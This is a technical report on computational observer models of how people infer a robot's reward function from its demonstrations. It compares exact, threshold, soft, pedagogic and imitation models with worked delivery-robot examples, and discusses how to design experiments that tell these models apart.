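# Fitting and comparing models of how people infer a robot's reward from examples

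## What an observer model is and what it means for one to describe people

An observer model is a computational account of how a person's beliefs about a robot's objective change as the person watches the robot act. Researchers in human-robot interaction build such models because a robot can choose which behavior to show, and a good choice depends on what people will conclude from it.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) is about helping people predict what a robot will do in situations where they have never seen it act. In one example, a self-driving car brakes sharply to merge behind another vehicle. This may frighten a passenger, though probably not one who already knows that the car prioritizes safety far above speed. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) adds the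 examples of an engineer who must certify a delivery robot for all the terrain it might encounter, and the owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how much clutter can stay on the floor. All these people see a little behavior and have to generalize from it. One account is that they work out what the robot is trying to achieve, and then ask what would achieve it in the new situation.

### Reward functions and the behavior that follows from them

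A reward function is a rule that scores a robot's behavior. In nearly all the work on observer models it is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, meaning everything the robot does from start to finish in one environment. Each φ measures one feature of the trajectory, such as its length, and each numbered θ is the reward weight that sets how much that feature counts. Without a number, θ stands for the whole list of weights. This form is less restrictive than it looks because a feature can be a complicated function of the trajectory.

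The simulated car that Huang and colleagues used has five weighted features: closeness to the other car (−64), squared acceleration (−0.1), squared deviation from the initial speed (−1), turning (−0.1), and distance from the goal (−0.5). These weights are not directly comparable, because the researchers rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but left closeness on its own scale. They describe the car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance, even though closeness has by far the largest weight in magnitude. This difference in scale affects whether an experimenter should ask people about weights at all.

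The weights and the environment together determine the optimal trajectory, which is the one with the highest score among all those possible in that environment (ties aside). Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 point for every step. If a detour around the mud takes two extra steps, the robot takes the detour, because it loses 2 points instead of 3. If the detour takes four extra steps, it drives through the mud. The weights are worth knowing because they stay the same when the behavior changes, so someone who has them and can plan can work out what the robot will do in any environment.

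### Inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed

Planning computes behavior from reward weights, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights from behavior, assuming that the behavior pursues some reward more or less well. Engineers developed IRL so that machines could learn what a human demonstrator wanted. In an observer model, the human watches the robot and infers its weights. Dragan (2017) presents the two inference problems together in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, and their equations differ only in the subscripts that mark who is watching whom.

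The idea that people reason in roughly this way comes from cognitive science. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people expect others to act approximately rationally and use that expectation to infer the goal behind an action. It compares this inference to vision, which recovers a scene from an image, and takes it to be just as effortless and unconscious, so the model does not require people to calculate probabilities knowingly. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews experiments in which adults, children and even infants reason about other agents' goals and the costs of their actions in ways consistent with this account. The review also states that people's own decisions violate the axioms of rational choice. People who choose badly can still assume that others choose well, and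 this assumption is correct for a robot that really does maximize its reward.

Bayes' rule gives the inference a definite form. After a person has seen n examples, where an example is one piece of robot behavior in one environment, the person's belief about the weights is

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The left side is the posterior, the probability the person gives to the weights θ after seeing the examples. P(θ) is the prior, the probability the person gave them before. Each factor P(ξᵢ | θ) is a likelihood, which is how probable the person would find example i if the robot had the weights θ. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right side has to be divided by its total over all candidate weights to make the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihoods can be multiplied because, as Huang and colleagues note, θ contains everything needed to compute the probability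 of a trajectory in a known environment, so once θ is given, one example gives no further information about another. The model therefore also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the person's final belief, which may not hold because people forget and get tired.

For example, suppose a person watching the delivery robot knows that it loses 1 point per step and considers only three possible penalties for crossing a patch of mud: 1, 3 or 6 points, each with probability one third. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch. If the penalty were 1, the robot would have driven through, so a strict observer gives that candidate a likelihood of 0 and the other two a likelihood of 1. Penalties of 3 and 6 now each have probability one half. The robot then crosses a patch that it could have avoided with four extra steps. If the penalty were 6, it would have gone around, so only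 3 remains.

This strictness was a choice. Someone who is unsure whether the detour was the best route might still think a cost of 1 is possible. Huang and colleagues point out that, when Bayes' rule is used this way, modeling people's inference comes down to modeling the likelihood, and the candidate observer models differ mainly in how much they lower the probability of weights that explain an example imperfectly. The models all make the large assumption that the person already knows which features matter. Lee and colleagues ensured this in their experiment by telling participants the features, so that they had to infer only the weights.

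### Why different weights can produce the same behavior

In the mud example, two observations were enough because there were only three candidates. If any weight were possible, the two observations would show only that the penalty for crossing a patch is between two and four steps. A robot with a penalty of 2.5 would have behaved exactly like the robot with a penalty of 3.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a general version of this fact. The behavioral equivalence class of a policy (a rule that fixes what the robot does in every state) is the set of all reward weights under which that policy is optimal. An example has such a class too: all the weights under which the behavior in it would have been optimal. One can compute the class from inequalities. At each point in the example the robot took some action a when it could have taken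 another action b. Let μ_a be the list of feature totals the robot expects to collect by taking a and following its policy afterwards, and μ_b the list for taking b and then doing the same. If a was optimal, then

θ · (μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying the entries pairwise and adding up. Every such inequality cuts the space of weights in two with a flat boundary through the origin and discards one side. The region that survives all the cuts is the equivalence class.

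Because the boundaries pass through the origin, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number keeps them in the same region. Weights of −3 and −1 give the same behavior as −30 and −10, so an observer can infer only the ratios between weights from behavior. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which also excludes the useless solution in which every weight is zero and any behavior is optimal.

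How much else remains undetermined depends on the environment. Brown and Niekum give a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, in which the robot heads for an exit. One demonstration of the optimal policy shows that neither color has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still have equal rewards. A single demonstration from the top right corner, where the robot detours around the grey cell, would have determined the equivalence class of the entire policy. Similarly, a car on an empty highway stays in its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance from other cars. Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 highway environments and judged most of them uninformative because the car could reach its goal without dealing with the other vehicle.

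If two sets of weights lead to the same trajectory, an observer cannot tell them apart from the behavior alone. A person who still favors one is relying on something else, perhaps the prior or an assumption about why this example was shown. Brown and Niekum describe a learning algorithm for a student who knows that a teacher chose the example. Among weights that explain the behavior equally well, the student favors those for which this example would have been a good choice. People may well do the same when they know that a robot is trying to teach them, but the formula above accounts for this only if the likelihood includes it.

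Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Brown and Niekum prove that a learner who infers any weights in the equivalence class of the robot's policy, other than weights that reward every state equally, loses no reward by planning with them. The harm comes from weights that lead to the same behavior in the environments the person has seen but different behavior in a new one.

### Choosing examples with an observer model

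A robot with an observer model can compute what a person would believe after seeing each example it might show, and then show the one that would lead the person to assign the most probability to its true weights. Huang and colleagues choose up to ten examples this way, one at a time, and stop when no further example helps. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, also test the learner during teaching and use the answers to correct their model of the learner's beliefs.

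The choice of examples can only be as good as the observer model used to make it. A single well-chosen driving example was enough to identify the car's weights for an observer who rules out every set of weights under which the behavior would have been even slightly suboptimal. A person is unlikely to learn as much from that example.

### Three claims about what a model does

Saying that an observer model "describes people" can mean at least three things, and researchers do not always distinguish them. For instance, Huang and colleagues wanted to find out which model best captures users' inferences, but they compared models by how well the examples each one selected taught people, without fitting any of the models to people's answers. How well a model's examples teach people and how well the model captures their inferences are different questions that require different data.

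The belief claim is that the model reproduces what people believe about the reward after seeing the examples. The relevant data are people's reports of which goal or trade-off they think the robot has and how sure they are. Baker and colleagues collected such judgments by showing people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asking about the figures' goals, during the action in one experiment and afterward in another. Goals are easy to ask about, but weights are much harder. Huang and colleagues did not ask about weights, reasoning that participants cannot be asked to write down a θ.

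The prediction claim is that the model predicts people's answers about situations they have not seen. Here the data are people's choices, and the model's score is the probability it gave to those choices, whether or not people were right about the robot. In *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, for example, Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024) had people steer a robot through a rearranged grid in which each kind of cell kept its old cost, and scored two models on the routes people took.

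The teaching claim is that people learn well from the examples the model selects. Testing it requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to sets of examples chosen by different methods, then counts how often they correctly predict the robot's behavior in new environments. The result may depend on how hard the test questions are. In the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, examples chosen with a model of the learner's beliefs improved performance on hard questions but worsened it on easy ones.

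A model can succeed on one of these claims and fail on another. A person may hold exactly the beliefs the model predicts but plan a route badly. The model will then be right about the beliefs but wrong about the answers, unless it also includes an account of how people turn beliefs into answers. A model can also predict people's answers perfectly and be wrong about their beliefs. On a grid, a detour that returns to the same route adds an even number of steps, so a person who thinks crossing a patch of mud is as bad as taking 2.5 extra steps will give the same answers as one who thinks it is as bad as taking 3.5, as long as each test involves a single patch. If people simply copy what the robot did in similar places, a model could even predict their answers without including any beliefs about reward.

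The step from prediction to teaching seems to me the least secure, because of how the examples are selected. Ho and Griffiths say that a model of human decisions for engineers should be accurate in a given context and generalize to any context where the engineer needs predictions. Selecting examples depends heavily on generalization. The robot searches thousands of environments for the one from which the model predicts people will learn most, and such a search tends to find environments where the model overestimates how much people will learn. A model can therefore predict people's answers well after ordinary examples but poorly after the examples it would select.

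Good teaching is weak evidence that the observer model is right. Huang and colleagues simulated learners that each followed one observer model exactly. Examples chosen for a learner who judges trajectories by the physical distance between them also worked fairly well for learners who followed other rules. The strictest learner did equally well with all eight sets of examples, including a random one, so an experimenter could not have told from its final score alone which model had chosen the examples.

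To test all three claims, a researcher must therefore specify the candidate models in enough detail to compute with, then design an experiment whose examples and questions can tell them apart. The next step is to specify how beliefs translate into probabilities of answers, so that each model can be fitted, and then to run simulations to check that the fitting and comparison recover the right answer when it is known. Only then does it make sense to compare the models on answers they were not fitted to, and afterward to test whether the best model can also be used to teach people. The report follows this order.

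## Writing down the candidate models

The candidate observer models differ mainly in their formula for the likelihood P(ξ | θ). A constructed example shows that small changes to this formula can change which rewards a model predicts people will tell apart.

A delivery robot has two routes to its goal. The direct route crosses one muddy tile, and the other avoids the mud but is 3 steps longer. (The tiles are hexagonal, so a detour can add an odd number of steps.) A person watching knows that the robot loses 1 point for each step. They think it loses an extra 0, 2, 4 or 8 points for crossing the mud, each with probability 0.25. The robot takes the detour.

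If the penalty for mud is 0, the robot has wasted 3 points. If the penalty is 2, it has wasted 1 point. If the penalty is 4 or 8, the detour was the best route and the robot has wasted nothing.

### Ruling rewards out

For the exact observer, a reward either explains the example perfectly or is impossible:

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if θ·φ(ξ) ≥ θ·φ(ξ′) for every possible trajectory ξ′ in the environment, and 0 otherwise

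Here θ·φ(ξ) is the trajectory's score under θ. In the mud example, the person rules out costs of 0 and 2 and assigns a probability of 0.50 to each of the other two costs. If two rewards are both still possible after an example, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change.

Huang and colleagues object that this requires people to judge whether a trajectory is the best of all possible trajectories under every reward they are considering. Their threshold observer is more lenient:

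P(ξ | θ) = 1 if d(ξ_θ, ξ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

ξ_θ is the trajectory that θ would have produced in the same environment, d is some measure of the distance between two trajectories, and τ is the person's tolerance. Suppose that d is the number of points wasted and τ is 1. A mud cost of 2 now survives, because the detour wasted only 1 point, and the probabilities become 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. With τ = 0 and the same distance, the threshold observer is the exact observer.

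A threshold observer eliminates fewer rewards than an exact one, but the eliminations are just as permanent, and showing the same detour again doesn't change the posterior. The posterior also changes in jumps as τ varies. In this example, any tolerance from 0 to just below 1 gives the same posterior as the exact observer, and any tolerance from 1 to just below 3 leaves three rewards.

### Making rewards less probable

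The soft observer never eliminates a reward completely. It gives a reward less probability the further the example is from what that reward would have produced:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λ d(ξ_θ, ξ))

The sensitivity λ sets how quickly the probability falls as the distance grows. With λ = 0.5 and points wasted as the distance, the right-hand side is 0.22 for a mud cost of 0, 0.61 for a cost of 2, and 1 for costs of 4 and 8. Dividing by the total of 2.83 gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.21, 0.35 and 0.35. At λ = 0 the person would learn nothing from any example, and as λ grows these probabilities approach the exact observer's.

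Repeated examples keep changing a soft observer's beliefs. After five identical detours, the probability it assigns to a mud cost of 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.04, while a threshold observer with τ = 1 would still assign it 0.33. Whether people's beliefs also keep changing when they see the same example again is an empirical question. Researchers don't know τ or λ in advance, so they have to assume values or estimate them from people's answers.

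### Three ways to measure distance

Both the threshold and the soft observer need a distance. Huang and colleagues define three, each corresponding to a different idea of what people find hard to distinguish.

The reward distance is the one used so far, the score lost by following ξ when θ would have preferred ξ_θ:

d(ξ_θ, ξ) = θ·φ(ξ_θ) − θ·φ(ξ)

This measure can't be negative, because ξ_θ has the highest score under θ. It describes people who have trouble comparing the total scores of two trajectories. Two trajectories that look nothing alike can be very close by this measure if their scores are similar.

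The Euclidean distance ignores the score and compares where the robot was at each moment:

d(ξ_θ, ξ) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(θ) − sₜ‖

Here sₜ is the robot's state at time t in the example, sₜ(θ) is its state at that time on the trajectory θ would have produced, and T is the number of time steps. This formula suits people who confuse trajectories that look alike. If the state includes both position and speed, their units affect the result, so the researcher may need to rescale them. In the mud example, the direct route ends 3 steps early, so the researcher also has to decide where the robot is during those steps, perhaps waiting at the goal.

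The strategy distance is coarser still. It is 0 if both trajectories follow the same strategy and infinite if they do not. In the driving simulator, for example, a car that has to merge can speed up and go in front of the other car or slow down and go behind it. An observer using this distance treats all the ways of merging behind as equivalent. When distances can only be 0 or infinity, the threshold and soft observers give identical results, so the two kinds of observer and three distances produce five different models rather than six.

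In the mud example, the observer's inference depends on the choice of distance. Mud costs of 0 and 2 would both send the robot down the direct route. The Euclidean distance depends on θ only through the route θ would produce, so it treats these two costs the same. If the two routes are on average one tile apart, a soft Euclidean observer with λ = 0.5 assigns the four costs probabilities of 0.19, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.31. The reward distance separates 0 from 2 because the detour is a bigger mistake when the mud cost is 0. A strategy observer that treats going around and going through as different strategies agrees with the exact observer.

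The reward distance also depends on the overall scale of the weights, which cannot be inferred from behavior, so τ and λ are meaningful only once that scale is fixed. In the mud example, the cost of a step sets the scale. The Euclidean and strategy distances avoid the problem because they compare only trajectories.

### What the robot could have done instead

The ∝ in the soft observer's formula leaves open whether to normalize. P(ξ | θ) should be a probability distribution over trajectories, so for each θ its values for all possible trajectories should add up to 1. One can ensure this by dividing exp(−λ d) by its total over all trajectories, or skip the division and use exp(−λ d) directly in Bayes' rule. The values 0.08, 0.21, 0.35 and 0.35 above come from skipping the division.

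If mud costs 4, the detour wastes nothing and gets a value of 1, while the direct route would waste 1 point and gets exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Normalizing gives the detour a probability of 1/1.61, or 0.62. If mud costs 8, the direct route would waste 5 points, so the detour's probability is 0.92. For mud costs of 0 and 2, it is 0.18 and 0.38. Applying Bayes' rule to these four probabilities gives the last row of the table.

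| Observer (reward distance) | Mud costs 0 | Mud costs 2 | Mud costs 4 | Mud costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the example | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Threshold, τ = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Soft, λ = 0.5, unnormalized | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Soft, λ = 0.5, normalized over the two routes | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Only the normalized observer distinguishes a cost of 4 from a cost of 8. The unnormalized formula measures how much the robot lost by taking the detour, which is zero in both cases. The normalized formula also accounts for how bad the alternative was. A robot that sometimes makes mistakes would quite often drive through mud with a cost of 4, since that is only 1 point worse than the detour, but would rarely drive through mud with a cost of 8. The detour is therefore better evidence for a cost of 8 than for a cost of 4.

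This difference grows with repetition. After five identical detours, the unnormalized observer still assigns probability 0.48 each to costs of 4 and 8, while the normalized observer assigns 0.87 to a cost of 8 and 0.12 to a cost of 4. If the true cost is 4 and the robot never makes mistakes, the normalized observer becomes more confident in the wrong cost with each detour, because it expects an error-prone robot, which would probably have driven through the mud at least once if the cost were 4.

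Huang and colleagues tried both versions and found that normalizing made very little difference in their driving domain, so they left it out. This can happen when the total over the alternatives is about the same for every reward under consideration. In the mud example, this total ranges from 1.08 to 1.61, which is enough to matter. The driving result may not hold in other environments, particularly those with few routes.

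### Why the soft observer is also a model of a noisy robot

The normalized soft observer with the reward distance turns out to be a well-known model from another setting. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from GPS records. Drivers do not always take the best route, so no single reward need make all the recorded behavior optimal. The researchers looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average feature totals matched those of the drivers, and many distributions do. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference among routes beyond what the match requires. It has the form

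P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′. Routes with equal scores are equally probable, and the probability rises exponentially with the score. The formula remains in use: *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives it in the same form.

In the taxi study, the noise belongs to the demonstrator. Huang and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the robot behaves perfectly and the person watching is imprecise, and point out that the two assumptions lead to the same model. To see why, write out the soft observer's formula with the reward distance:

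exp(−λ d(ξ_θ, ξ)) = exp(λ θ·φ(ξ)) × exp(−λ θ·φ(ξ_θ))

The last factor contains the best possible score under θ. It doesn't depend on which trajectory the robot actually took, so it is the same for every trajectory in the environment and cancels when one divides by the total:

exp(−λ d(ξ_θ, ξ)) / Σ exp(−λ d(ξ_θ, ξ′)) = exp(λ θ·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(λ θ·φ(ξ′))

Both sums run over all possible trajectories ξ′. The right-hand side is the maximum-entropy formula with λθ in place of θ. The taxi model has no separate λ because the overall size of its weights has the same effect.

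The factor is the same for every trajectory, so dividing by the sum over trajectories cancels it. Without that division it affects the inference, because it differs between rewards and Bayes' rule compares rewards. The unnormalized observer therefore isn't quite the maximum-entropy model. It replaces Z(θ), a sum over all trajectories, with the largest term in that sum. This makes little difference if one trajectory dominates the sum, or if the ratio between the sum and its largest term is about the same for every reward.

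Another derivation explains why the formula is the same whether the robot or the person watching it makes the errors. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the maximum-entropy formula by adding random errors to the reward. It assumes that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Suppose a person misjudges each route's score under θ by a random error of this kind and picks the route that seems best. The person is as likely to pick the detour as a robot would be if it made these errors itself and the person made none.

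We therefore can't tell which kind of noise is present from people's reports of what they believe about the reward, but we might be able to tell from what they expect the robot to do. Someone who thinks the robot makes mistakes should expect it to take a worse route now and then, while someone who trusts the robot but not their own arithmetic should not.

The maximum-entropy formula compares whole routes, but many otherwise similar models give each action a probability and multiply these along the route. Usually an action's probability is proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the best total reward the robot can still collect after taking that action. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first action. Comparing whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Going action by action gives one half to the third route and one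 quarter to each of the two that start the same way, only because of where the junctions are. On 7,403 taxi trips that had not been used for fitting, the most probable route under the whole-route model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3 percent for the action-by-action model. This advantage is small, and it concerns how drivers choose routes, not how an observer imagines a robot choosing them. The two methods agree in the mud example because it has only one choice.

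### An observer who expects to be taught

All these observers ignore the possibility that the robot chose the example to teach them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, build a model of such teaching in three steps. They begin with a demonstrator who is merely doing the task, and write P_Doing(ξ | θ) for the probability that this demonstrator produces ξ, calculated action by action. (They divide by their λ where the formulas above multiply, so a small λ in their paper means high sensitivity.) An observer then applies Bayes' rule to that behavior:

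P_Observing(θ | ξ) ∝ P_Doing(ξ | θ) × P(θ)

Finally, a demonstrator who wants to show the reward chooses behavior according to how well it would convince this observer:

P_Showing(ξ | θ) = P_Observing(θ | ξ)^α / Σ P_Observing(θ | ξ′)^α

The sum runs over everything the demonstrator could have shown. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows the demonstrator becomes almost certain to choose the most convincing demonstration.

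Ho and colleagues prove a simple consequence for a small grid with two goals, X and Y. Two routes to X are equally short, but one is more ambiguous because a slightly erratic robot heading for Y is more likely to stray onto it. A robot that is only doing the task has no reason to avoid the ambiguous route, while one that is showing its goal prefers the other, even though reaching X by either route already reveals the goal.

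This is a model of the demonstrator, and the experiments in the paper tested people who were demonstrating. It left open whether observers make use of a demonstrator's intention to teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *Communication in Action*, later developed an account that covers interpreting such demonstrations as well as producing them. To obtain the observer who expects to be taught, one applies Bayes' rule again, with P_Showing as the likelihood:

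P(θ | ξ) ∝ P_Showing(ξ | θ) × P(θ)

A robot that chooses examples usually behaves optimally in each environment and chooses only which environment to show, so here the sum in P_Showing runs over the available environments. Suppose that the robot in the mud example could instead have shown a patch that takes 7 extra steps to avoid, and that it assumes an exact observer. If mud costs 8, the robot would avoid that patch too, and the observer would be certain of the cost. After the 3-step detour, the observer would give 8 a probability of only 0.50. If mud costs 4, the robot would drive through the 7-step patch and the observer would give the true cost a probability of one third, so the 3-step detour is the better choice. A person who knows all this and sees the 3-step detour should therefore lean towards 4. With α = 1, the probabilities are 0.64 for 4 and 0.36 for 8, and as α grows the person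 becomes certain of 4.

The normalized soft observer leaned towards 8 after the same detour. The two models therefore predict that a person's belief will move in different directions, which is much easier to detect than a difference in how far it moves. But the prediction depends on what else the person thinks the robot could have shown, which an experimenter can control only by telling them.

Expecting to be taught is also risky. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make when learning from a person's demonstrations. It can take deliberate teaching for ordinary behavior, or ordinary behavior for deliberate teaching. The paper proves that the second mistake always leads to worse results in a game where both sides want the same outcome. If this also holds when the robot demonstrates and the person learns, people who have been told that a robot is teaching them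 could be badly misled by one that is just doing its task.

### Predicting actions without a reward

In the imitation model, which has no reward weights, people predict the robot's action in a new situation from what it did in similar ones. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, consider this plausible because people sometimes rely on past experience instead of planning when making their own decisions, and because, according to one psychological theory, people classify new objects by their similarity to remembered ones.

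Their version is a Gaussian random field. Every state the robot could be in becomes a point in a graph, and the line between two points has a weight v(s, s′) that is larger the more similar the states are. Take the case of two actions, coded 0 and 1. States from the examples have the value of the action the robot took there. Every other state has the weighted average of all the states connected to it:

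f(s) = Σ v(s, s′) f(s′) / Σ v(s, s′)

The values of f at the unseen states depend on one another as well as on the examples, so the model solves these equations together. In effect, the observed actions spread through the graph between similar states. The model then predicts action 1 wherever f(s) is above 0.5. If there are more than two actions, it repeats the calculation for each action against all the rest.

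Suppose a person has seen the robot go around one muddy patch (coded 1) and through another (coded 0), and the only new patch is twice as similar to the first as to the second. The new patch then has a value of 2/3, and the model predicts that the robot will go around it. The number of steps in the detour affects this prediction only if the similarity measure includes it.

An observer who infers rewards can make a different prediction from the imitation model. Suppose both have only the single 3-step detour from the main example, and avoiding a new mud patch would take 10 extra steps. None of the four possible mud penalties is above 8, so an observer who plans with any of them expects the robot to drive through. The imitation model predicts another detour because its only example is a detour.

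The imitation model does not include θ, so it has no P(ξ | θ) and no posterior over rewards to put in the table. It therefore doesn't describe what people believe the robot's reward is, and we can compare it with the other models only through the answers it predicts.

### What the formulas leave open

A reward-based observer model also needs a prior, a set of candidate rewards and a set of features. The imitation model needs only the features, but its predictions depend heavily on them. In a grid world, Lage and colleagues gave the imitation model the colors of the current and neighboring tiles, but gave the reward-based model only the current tile's color. Imitation cannot look ahead, so it needs some information about what is nearby. But when two models use different features, a difference in how well they fit people may come from the features rather than from how people reason.

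The prior can also hide differences between models. In the mud example, suppose an unnormalized soft observer has a prior that makes a cost of 8 about one and a half times as probable as a cost of 4. After seeing the example, this observer would have the same ratio between the two probabilities as the normalized observer with a uniform prior. For any single example, some prior will make the soft observers agree completely. If each model has its own freely adjustable prior, a researcher may therefore be unable to tell the models apart. Using one prior for all the models, or asking people what they believe before they see any examples, removes some of this freedom.

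A uniform prior is not neutral either, because it depends on which rewards are on the list. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues used eight rewards, one for each way of making three tile colors safe or dangerous, and their participants knew these were the only possibilities. There is no such natural list when reward weights can take any value. If the person in the mud example also considered a cost of 6, with all five costs equally probable, then after the same detour an exact observer's probability that mud costs more than 5 would be two thirds instead of one half.

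Finally, the observer has to know what the robot could have done. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a walker who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but goes to the restaurant, because she does not realize that an unlocked building leads to the courtyard where the bakery is. An observer who assumes that she knows every route concludes that she prefers fast food. Their alternative infers the reward together with T̃, the walker's own understanding of where she can go:

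P(θ, T̃ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ, T̃) × P(θ, T̃)

One hundred people judged what such walkers knew and wanted, and their answers were much closer to this joint model's than to those of a model that inferred only the reward.

When the demonstrator is a robot, the observer is more likely to be the one who lacks knowledge. If the person in the mud example believes that the robot's wheels cannot enter mud, then they see the detour as the only route. Every possible cost explains the detour equally well, so the exact, threshold and soft observers all keep a probability of 0.25 on each cost.

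## Designing the experiment: which examples to show and what to ask

When a person believes that the robot cannot enter mud, the exact, threshold and soft observers all predict the same answers, so even thousands of answers in that situation would not show which observer describes people best. This problem can be much harder to notice in other experiments. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, mention cognitive models that researchers found to be indistinguishable under certain conditions only after running a large number of experiments. Valentin and colleagues recommend calculating how informative a design will be, because good designs can be counterintuitive.

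### Calculating where the models disagree

Return to the person in the previous section's mud example, who considers mud costs of 0, 2, 4 and 8 equally likely and sees the robot take a 3-step detour. The experimenter then shows a new muddy patch and asks whether the robot will go around it. Someone who infers rewards expects a detour if the mud costs more than the extra steps. If people say "around" as often as their belief makes it probable, the models predict these shares of "around" answers:

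| Extra steps around the new patch | Exact | Threshold, τ = 1 | Soft, unnormalized | Soft, normalized | Imitation | Bits, all five models | Bits, without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0 |
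| 5, after seeing the same detour five times | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The last two columns give the expected information gain, which is how much one answer should reduce our uncertainty about which model is right:

EIG = Σ_m P(m) Σ_y P(y | m) log₂ [P(y | m) / P(y)]

Here m is a model, y is an answer, and P(y) is the probability of that answer averaged over the models, which start out equally probable. A yes-or-no answer can give at most 1 bit of information. In *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs*, Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues (2016) automated the search for experiments with a high expected information gain, so the researcher only has to specify the competing models and the space of possible experiments. They tested the method on sequence prediction and categorization.

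The 10-step question has by far the highest gain, but only because it separates imitation from everything else. It doesn't help identify which reward-based observer is right. The 3-step question mostly separates the exact observer from the others. The 5-step question barely distinguishes the reward-based observers after one detour but does so fairly well after five, by which time the normalized soft observer has become confident that mud costs 8. Examples and questions therefore have to be chosen together, and a single score for a whole design can hide its failure to separate two of the models.

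For two models, we can calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_y P₁(y) ln [P₁(y) / P₂(y)], which is how much an answer favors the first model in log-likelihood, on average, when that model is right. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) describes maximizing this quantity as the classic approach to optimal design. Suppose the normalized soft observer is right and we want the answers to favor it over the threshold observer by 20 to 1. With the 5-step question after one detour, the divergence is 0.024 and we need about 125 answers. After five detours, the divergence is 0.62 and we need about 5.

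Such calculations are too optimistic for two reasons. First, people make mistakes. According to the table, a single "through" answer to the 10-step question would rule out imitation permanently. One answer shouldn't be enough to do that, so the simulated answers need to include some errors, which the next section explains how to model. Second, the table assumes that we know τ and λ. If τ is below 1, for instance, no question in the table could distinguish the threshold observer from the exact one.

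Valentin and colleagues handle unknown parameters by drawing them from a prior. Their procedure simulates answers for many parameter values, estimates the information gain, adjusts the design and repeats until the gain stops improving. Because it uses machine learning to estimate the gain, it also works for models that researchers can simulate but whose likelihood they cannot compute. In tests on tasks where people repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs, they identified the correct model significantly better with the optimized designs than with commonly used ones.

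Questions that measure learning well may be poor for comparing models. Huang and colleagues offered four trajectories per question and made sure the wrong ones scored below a cutoff under the robot's true weights. This gives each question a clear right answer, but it also removes the near misses, where an exact observer and a threshold observer would be most likely to differ. Easy questions may also fail to distinguish the models, since every model may predict the right answer. Lee and colleagues estimate difficulty by how informative the robot's behavior in the test would have been as an example, given what the person already believes. Behavior that would have taught the person a lot is hard to predict, and in their study this measure correlated well with people's performance and confidence.

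### Changing the layout but not the rewards

The 10-step question exposes imitation because it keeps the rewards the same but changes the layout. Ibs and colleagues built their experiment around this kind of transfer condition. Their 17 participants guided a robot across a foreign planet, shown as a grid of 7 by 5 cells. Each cell's appearance indicated how much fuel it took to cross, but nobody told the participants the fuel amounts or the target's location. On each of 32 trials, they saw five demonstrations of optimal routes and then moved the robot themselves, once in the same layout and once in a rearranged one.

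In the original layout, a person can do well by joining a demonstrated route and following it, and someone who had inferred the costs would often do the same. In the rearranged layout, that route no longer exists. Someone who has inferred the costs can plan a new one, while an imitator looks for a cell with similar surroundings and repeats the action the robot took there. If the robot moved right from a grey cell with a red cell above it, the imitation model may predict "right" again even though the target is now on the left.

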